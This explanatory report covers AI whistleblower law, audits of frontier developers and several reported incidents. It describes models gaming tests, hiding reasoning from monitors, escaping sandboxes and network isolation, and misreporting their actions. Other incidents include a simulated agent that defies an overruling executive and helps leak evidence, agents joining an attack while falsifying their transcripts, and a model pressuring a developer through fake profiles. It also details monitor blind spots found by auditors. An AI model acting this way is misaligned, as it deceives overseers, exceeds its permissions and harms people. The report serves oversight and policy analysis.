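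OpenAI didn't answer the criticism of its culture directly. It said that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports the second claim but doesn't refute Robinson, whose argument was about how the company works between such decisions.

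The Axios report of 24 November cited many more sources, over two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave less detail about each claim. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources' two main concerns are that models trained with rewards for passing tests can learn to game the tests and bypass safety restrictions, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give monitors misleading explanations.

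Some sources described tests in which systems had become difficult, or at times impossible, to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The coverage doesn't identify the models or tests, say how often the behaviour occurred, or mention any test records that Axios had seen. The report also includes insiders' opinions. Some thought developers could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

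Axios had two dozen sources, so its report is unlikely to rest on one disgruntled employee. But many of them may have heard about the same few tests in the same meetings, so they shouldn't be counted as two dozen independent observations. People who talk to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. The sources disagreed about what to do, though, which is some evidence that Axios didn't speak only to people who wanted training to stop.

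OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today reported that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. In the replies quoted, neither company confirmed or denied that its models conceal their reasoning.

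What OpenAI had already published gives some support to the sources' claims. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. Jain had also confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its actions. But a model can do that without hiding its reasoning, so this doesn't confirm the more alarming claim.

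Outsiders can check what Axios reported about the models' abilities more easily than what it reported about hidden reasoning. Mathematicians can examine the proofs that unreleased models helped produce, including one that an Anthropic mathematician presented for the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Checking whether a model hides its reasoning would require access to the model or its transcripts. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the report by saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

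### What happened in AIWI's cases

A few prominent disclosures don't show what usually happens when an employee speaks up, so AIWI searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies. It found more than 70 and concentrated on those about AI safety risks or frontier AI companies. By March 2026 it had published 22 cases, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to review the case studies, though not all replied.

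According to AIWI's entries, four of the six named whistleblowers first raised their concerns inside the company: Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. For Frances Haugen of Facebook and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, the entries list only outside channels. AIWI gives no comparable share for the anonymous cases, but it says that in each of them the internal channels did not exist for that concern, were inadequate or were part of what the insiders were reporting.

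The results varied. After Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, Microsoft updated some safety features. He still works there. According to AIWI, Krupski's safety reports contributed to a recall of 2 million Teslas. He won two legal cases but received only about £10,000 in compensation and remained unemployed. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. AIWI says on its website that his case influenced SB 53, but says in its newsletter that the direct link is unknown.

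AIWI found that all six named cases led to some form of impact on the company. This provides very little evidence about whether other people who report problems are likely to have an impact, because AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and a case that researchers can find in news reports and congressional records has almost certainly received some. AIWI also says that the effectiveness of the changes remains uncertain.

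The collection also can't include reports that managers ignored and employees then dropped, because nobody outside the company would know about them, which is the file drawer problem again. Suppose managers ignore concerns from 60 employees, of whom 54 give up and six go to the press and get results. A collection of public cases will show a 100% success rate, although 90% of the employees achieved nothing. The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring would have remained among the unknown failures if the Times had not reported on their emails.

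AIWI limits its finding to the named cases, and there are good reasons not to extend it to anonymous ones. A company may find it easier to dismiss a source nobody can question, and an anonymous source can't easily testify or correct a false denial. Yet some anonymous disclosures have had large effects. After the Meta document became public, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

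Employees who speak anonymously may also be identified. AIWI cites a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news articles containing leaks with internal communications and identify who had seen the information. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information, without saying whether they had spoken to reporters. A company has a legitimate interest in finding someone who leaks trade secrets, but the same search could identify an employee whose disclosure of a safety problem may be legally protected.

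### A fictional cover-up at Anthropic

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation from research Anthropic published in July 2026. The simulation tested how an AI agent would behave if it believed its employer was hiding a serious risk. In the fictional scenario, Anthropic's own model helped an employee leak evidence of a safety problem that was being covered up.

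Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and placed it in a fictional Anthropic safety team, with access to staff messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The researchers led Atlas to find conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a model the fictional company was about to release.

Atlas told its team and then emailed a simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The simulated Amodei replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas said it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to raise the concern outside the company and helped her leak the information.

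Anthropic called the behaviour in the study clearly misaligned. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said it was an example of AI out of control even if the model's motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for a leak that an AI had encouraged. Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, warned against treating the result as a prediction of what Claude would do in a real workplace, because researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The instruction to do the right thing supports his point, though it doesn't explain why Atlas told the chief executive one thing and did another. Anthropic had not responded to the Bureau's request for comment when the article appeared.

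Anthropic's 14,000-word post didn't mention that the overruled executive was a simulation of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His name appeared only in the transcripts, which Anthropic had made available. In them, he appears to dismiss a safety warning, so a reporter who received an excerpt without its context could mistake a test of Claude for evidence of a real cover-up.

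## How does the law protect employees who report withheld findings?

Most employees who spoke up about AI testing in 2026 did so through reporters. California's whistleblower laws protect employees who go to a manager or an authority, but not those who go to the press. Reports to an authority usually stay confidential, so an employee can report a withheld finding to the state with full legal protection, and the public may never learn of it.

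### The steps of a protected report

A court can order a remedy for retaliation only if the worker meets several conditions. They must belong to a group that the law covers, and they must have reasonably believed that their information showed a breach of the law or, under some statutes, a serious danger. They must also have told someone on the law's list of recipients. A researcher who is right about a dangerous model can lose protection by telling someone else. Finally, the employer must have punished the worker for the report, for instance by firing or demoting them.

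An employee who reports a violation can be protected even if she is mistaken, as long as her belief is reasonable. Suppose an engineer reads an internal report of 12 sandbox escapes in 400 runs and finds nothing about them in the system card. She may reasonably believe that the company broke a disclosure rule, even if a lawyer later concludes that the rule didn't apply.

An employee who is protected from retaliation for telling the attorney general about a failed test can still break a valid contract by posting the transcripts online. Copying files is a separate problem, because SB 53 protects an employee who discloses "information" but has no clause on taking documents home. It is probably safer to give the authority the test's name, its date and where the company stores the log, so that officials can request the log themselves.

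### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53's whistleblower clauses apply to frontier developers of any size. They cover "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition of those incidents is slightly wider here than the one that governs companies' own reports, and it includes the theft of a model's weights even if the theft damages only property.

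That difference could extend the definition to many more people. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, notes that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of such a theft. On a narrow reading, the definition covers only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide.

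California's SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although commentators differ on which AI whistleblower laws do. Its definition covers "an employee", and the clauses don't mention contractors. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are legally an employee. Other contractors can't make that argument, although developers often hire contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations. The definition doesn't mention former employees either.

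Employees without risk duties can rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right. Because SB 53 made many disclosure failures violations of law, any employee can now report a missing transparency report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or an incident the company failed to report to the state. For withheld findings, the older law may matter more than SB 53's whistleblower clauses, since the omission is often the suspected violation.

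### The danger threshold and the list of recipients

Covered employees also have the right to report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so the act's high threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage still applies.

Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that employees would have to show more than a good-faith concern. The law requires "reasonable cause to believe", so an employee doesn't need to prove that the danger exists. LawAI regards this standard as favourable to whistleblowers and consistent with existing Californian law. Showing the size of the danger is harder, because one odd test result rarely reveals how many people a model could hurt at once. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would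 apparently not be enough, while New York's general law covers significant harm to even one person.

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, is not on this list. The general law still protects an employee who reports a suspected violation there, because the office is a government agency. For warnings about a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general is the better choice.

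Luskin asks whether the act means California's attorney general or the federal one. It fairly clearly means California's, because another clause requires "the Attorney General" to send the state's Legislature an annual summary of employees' reports. Luskin also asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which remains unclear. Luskin describes the clauses as protecting employees who "warn the public", but neither the public nor the press is on the list.

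The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety and security. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. The annual summaries, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so a withheld test result might appear as part of a count. It is uncertain what an official would do with a report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

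### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report internally and anonymously. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

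The quarterly rule could bring together warnings scattered across different teams, as they were before the Hugging Face attack, but it only helps if someone uses the channel. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending them a written one each year.

LawAI points out that an employee may use the anonymous reporting channel in good faith, but can sue for retaliation under SB 53 only with reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Suppose a researcher reports a hunch after seeing two strange transcripts, and his manager works out who sent the report and demotes him. He must show that he had reasonable grounds, and a sincere hunch may not be enough. The sender of a report may be easy to identify, because only a handful of people may have seen a particular test.

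### Retaliation and remedies

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who make protected reports, and from making any rule, policy or contract that prevents such reports. In court, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report.

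The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for raising those concerns. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would put more of the burden on the company in such a dispute, but only if the employee's warning qualified as a protected report, and child-safety concerns usually fall outside the law's definition of catastrophe.

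An employee can ask for a temporary court order before the case is over. The judge must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from reporting, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. An employee who wins may also recover reasonable attorney's fees.

The financial penalty is small. According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. LawAI expects lawsuits to be a better deterrent because employees can seek damages. Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't specify damages or back pay. Both have a point, since the act's remedies add to those in other California laws, which an employee may have to rely on for compensation. Luskin adds that SB 53 permits arbitration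 agreements. A company that uses one may be able to keep the dispute and its test records out of open court.

### Confidentiality agreements since 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms in their contracts kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because those laws protected reports of illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

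A confidentiality agreement restricts what someone may reveal. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, so it can silence former employees even if they would reveal nothing secret. OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo for such a promise when he left and threatened his equity, but dropped the threat after media coverage.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises their letter, which alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower payments. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

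OpenAI's current rules are much more permissive about reports to government. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January, allows staff to report in good faith to an outside authority without telling the company first. It lists the California attorney general's hotline as one place to report violations of SB 53. The policy also covers contractors and others who provide services to OpenAI. But a company policy offers weaker protection than a statute, and SB 53 does not cover contractors, so one who loses work after speaking up would have no claim under it.

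The policy gives no similar freedom to talk to the press. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct, and treats taking OpenAI's documents outside its computer systems as theft unless the law protects doing so. The company has legitimate reasons to guard its documents, and some could help an attacker, but the same rule also covers embarrassing test results that would not.

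OpenAI has separate internal processes for employees' reports of misconduct and for what its policy calls AI safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. One of its investigation teams typically handles credible allegations that someone broke the law or company policy. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

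Having both routes is sensible because researchers often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and treating every disagreement as an accusation would make them less willing to speak up. However, a result missing from a system card could fall under either route, because the policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern but treats breaking an AI safety law as misconduct. An employee who wants an investigation therefore has good reason to identify the law that the omission may have broken. For safety concerns, the policy commits the compliance team to following up after its review, whereas SB 53 entitles covered employees who use the anonymous channel to monthly updates.

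### Reporting to European authorities

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online reporting tool that lets people send evidence anonymously and answer officials' follow-up questions.

The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, former employees and job applicants, according to an appendix to OpenAI's policy. But it is narrower in one respect, because the person must be reporting a breach of EU law and not simply a danger. Leaving a failed test result out of a public system card may not be a breach if the company has already given the result to the AI Office in its confidential model report.

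European law can also protect someone who goes to a journalist, though only in limited circumstances. OpenAI's appendix describes three:

- the person reported the matter internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time the law allows;
- the person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest;
- the person reasonably believes that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

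The directive also protects a person who meets its conditions from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they were reporting. It doesn't excuse hacking into a system to get the documents.

### The proposed federal law

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law on AI, and failures to respond properly to a specific danger.

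The federal bill refers to a "substantial and specific" danger, almost the same words as SB 53, but doesn't require the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill could therefore cover a chatbot that failed its child-safety tests, even though the chatbot falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

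Under a Senate bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also void arbitration agreements, according to Luskin. Workers would have six years to bring a claim but wouldn't receive a financial reward for reporting under the bill, according to Legal 500.

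Accounts differ on whether the original bill covers independent contractors. Legal 500 and Luskin say it does, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons introduced that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The disagreement would matter only if Congress passed the original bill instead of the amendment.

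The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

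Another federal bill could weaken existing protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the federal AI package would replace state laws on frontier safety, including California's. Whether SB 53's whistleblower clauses would survive depends on the final wording. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that in November one of the package's authors was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws.

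### Three people and one missing test

In a hypothetical case, a large developer in California tests whether its new model can help someone make a pathogen, and the model gives expert-level help in 30 of 200 attempts. The company's safety framework required the test, but the company leaves it out of the system card and claims there that the model stayed below the danger threshold.

Three people know about the result. A safety researcher designed the test. A product engineer, who works on the app and has no risk duties, saw the figure on a slide at a launch meeting. A self-employed contractor wrote the prompts and read the answers. All three reasonably believe that the company broke SB 53 by omitting the result. The table shows whether SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law protects each of them from retaliation.

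| Person | Tells a manager | Tells the attorney general | Tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety researcher** | Yes, under both laws | Yes, under both laws | No |
| **Product engineer** | Yes, under the general law | Yes, under the general law | No |
| **Contracted tester** | No | No | No |

The tester read the model's answers but has no protection under either law. The tester can still contact the attorney general, but the developer could end the contract in response. If the tester worked for an outside evaluation company, the developer could stop using that company instead, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation.

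The engineer's protection depends on the suspected violation. If the system card had reported the 30 failures accurately, and the company had released the model anyway without breaking its framework, the engineer would have no violation to report. The researcher could still warn the attorney general about the danger, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen could plausibly harm more than 50 people.

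If the missing test had measured whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm, the researcher would probably lose that extra protection. Both employees could still use the general law if they reasonably believed the company had broken some other law, for example by telling parents the product was safe.

In the EU, all three could report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, and the tester would have the same kind of protection as the employees. Any of them might also be protected if they went to a journalist after the AI Office had failed to act in time. They would still have good reason not to hand over the transcripts, which contain instructions for making a pathogen. A journalist could report the omission using only the 30 failures in 200 attempts and the claim in the system card.

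### Should more people have protection?

One argument for wider coverage is that some findings will go unreported if the law leaves out people who run the tests, such as the contracted tester. Uncertainty also keeps people quiet, because employees who can't tell whether they are "covered", or whether a risk is catastrophic, could lose their jobs if they guess wrong. Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an employee had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them, since the warning might not have identified any violation.

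There are also good reasons for limits. An employee's report may describe an unfixed flaw or a way to get past a model's safeguards, which helps explain why the California Legislature kept such reports confidential. Testing companies such as Irregular work for several competing developers, so each client has reason to insist on strict confidentiality. LawAI wants broader protection but accepts that employees with risk duties are likely to make better-informed reports. Too many mistaken warnings could overwhelm officials who are still learning to assess them.

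Most of these concerns are about who receives the information. A confidential report to the attorney general exposes no more secrets if it comes from a contractor than from an employee. The case for protecting contractors, and for accepting warnings about smaller dangers, therefore seems strong as long as the reports go to an authority that can keep them secure. Mistaken reports would take up some of officials' time, but officials can set weak reports aside.

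Protecting disclosures to the press is harder to justify, because nobody can take back a dangerous method after a newspaper has printed it. The European approach of allowing publication when authorities fail to act is a reasonable compromise, but California would need to change more than its list of recipients to adopt it, because an employee who reports a missing test to the state might have no way of knowing whether anyone has looked into it. SB 53 requires companies to send monthly updates to employees who use the internal channel, but it doesn't require the attorney general to update employees who report to the state.

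## What can outside auditors see and publish?

A developer can also open its records to an outside auditor, who may then reveal a withheld finding without any employee risking their job. The auditor can do this only if they can see the relevant record, recognise its importance and have the right to report it.

The agreement between a developer and an auditor covers access, scope, independence and publication rights. Access determines which systems, files and staff the auditor can reach, and scope determines which questions the auditor may answer. Independence depends on who pays the auditor and what the auditor could lose by upsetting the developer. Publication rights determine how much of the results the auditor can make public. Good terms on one don't make up for bad terms on another. For example, if the developer can veto the report, the public may learn nothing even if the auditor has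 read every log.

### Four ways to check a developer's results

How much outside auditors could learn about the invented coding agent from the first section depends on their access. The agent escaped its sandbox in 12 of 400 runs, and 3 of those 12 had incomplete summaries. After retraining, it escaped in 2 of 400 runs, but the system card reported a rate of 0.1%.

Most outside assessors have tested models through an API, a connection that lets them send prompts to a model without seeing the developer's internal systems. An assessor who tested the retrained agent this way might find the fault, but if it appears in 1 in 200 runs, the assessor would have a 61% chance of missing it in 100 runs (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Testing would not reveal the 12 earlier escapes, because the developer has since changed the model.

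Other assessors review what a developer has written about its own models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year. A reviewer who saw the invented system card in draft could ask how many tests were combined to produce the 0.1% figure and whether earlier versions had done worse. But the answers would still come from the company, and nothing in the draft would lead the reviewer to ask about incomplete summaries.

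An auditor with the raw transcripts could find those summaries, given enough time and the right question. But the developer usually chooses which transcripts to hand over, and in the example a colleague had already deleted the crashed runs. An embedded evaluator could notice the gap in the run numbers and ask the engineer about it.

During a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found problems that outside testing would probably have missed. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, changing one setting made an internal agent's traffic look like something the monitors didn't cover. METR thought this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also discovered that the monitors were missing subagents, helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

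Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In January 2026, before METR's pilot, the team described level 1 as the best existing practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. The team's near-term goal for the most advanced developers is level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company's risks more broadly.

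An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and the team says that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A clean audit at level 1 is therefore weak evidence that a company has withheld nothing. It can also go out of date within days as the company changes its models, so the team wants each conclusion to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

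### Who controls publication?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four options for what the parties disclose to the public about an assessment: nothing, only that it took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report that includes the evidence and reasoning.

An agreement that provides for a report can also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the audit's purpose and dates. The clause may persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers who learn only that an independent audit took place may assume it went well.

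Disclosing that an audit took place has some value even when the findings stay secret, just as a clinical trial registry lets readers see which trials never published results. If a developer hires three auditors and blocks two of their reports, readers who know about all three audits can ask about the missing two.

The paper recommends against giving developers this power. It proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and keep editorial control. Developers could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and why it rejected any others.

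Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which includes the results of the March pilot, and let METR publish the report without their approval. But the report omits some supporting context and doesn't mark each omission, so readers can't tell which conclusions are missing some of their evidence.

Evaluators also need somewhere to take a serious finding that the developer ignores. The paper proposes that they report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body. METR's public account of the pilot doesn't describe any such process. Anthropic chose to act quickly, but the account doesn't say what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused.

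### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate its agents' behaviour at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already published as a guide to investigating such incidents, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

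METR's published guide included the question of whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, but the agreement excluded it, along with OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators put this in a footnote because they had no mandate to pursue it. The public learned about the German wiki nine days after the investigators published.

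The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, in early and mid-August, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could request data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

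### How the investigators checked for missing records

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. The company had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators used a separate record, a copy of the agents' message board.

On their second visit, the auditors drew 100 messages at random from the board and identified 15 that concerned the attack. They looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one and found only 3. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Anyone drawing conclusions from those transcripts could have missed important events.

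For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, this time selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of them. They sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact point where an agent wrote them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author. They estimated that the full set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

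Medical researchers used the FDA's files in the same way, but here OpenAI supplied both records. The investigators also had to accept OpenAI's assurance that it had not edited the transcripts, though they saw no sign of editing.

### Recognising what the records mean

The investigators had the records but misunderstood part of them. OpenAI gave them a full copy of the message board, about 1.2 million entries, late on the last day of their first visit. They took one frequent term for a phase of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work.

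The investigators discovered only on that visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false output, apparently from small tests. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its report would have omitted a finding that affects how far anyone can trust such records.

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts on their own, since many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were based on it. The investigators didn't catch it lying to them, but they could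 not rule out that it had.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model.

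A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is far more useful than no disclosure, because readers can see where the gaps are. But a less cooperative company could do much more damage with the power to remove any non-public fact.

METR took no payment for the work, though OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

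The investigators independently estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. None of them tried to alert a human, and they very rarely considered it. The investigators also estimated how complete the evidence was, which companies seldom do when they report on their own incidents.

OpenAI published its own report the same day, drawing partly on the investigators' work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their own report shouldn't be read as an endorsement of OpenAI's account of how it responded.

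### When a government body holds the records

UK AISI ran its cyber tests itself, so it didn't have to negotiate for transcripts when agents misbehaved. In August 2026 it published a report on 122 of its runs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, an Anthropic model created online profiles and used them to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code for an open-source project, but the developer did not approve it.

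The public therefore learned about a commercial model's behaviour from a body that doesn't sell AI models. UK AISI could choose its own questions, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to agree theirs with the company. But UK AISI was explaining a failure in its own tests, so, like a developer, it had a reputation to protect. It also couldn't tell from its records whether the same model had behaved this way inside Anthropic.

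### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include verifying that the company followed its safety practices, reporting incidents and helping assess how it trained its models. Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to host evaluators. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

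Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

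If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This improves on the terms at OpenAI in August. The exception for privileged material could still matter a great deal after an incident. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a serious breach, and their communications may contain the clearest account of what the company knew.

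Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a three-level system with only METR at the top. Evaluators in the middle receive less information but can publish without approval. Those at the bottom, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic could therefore stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable finding about biological weapons, although METR might come across the same evidence.

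OpenAI took longer to announce an arrangement, the November agreement with Apollo Research described in the first section.

### Payment, capture and the size of the job

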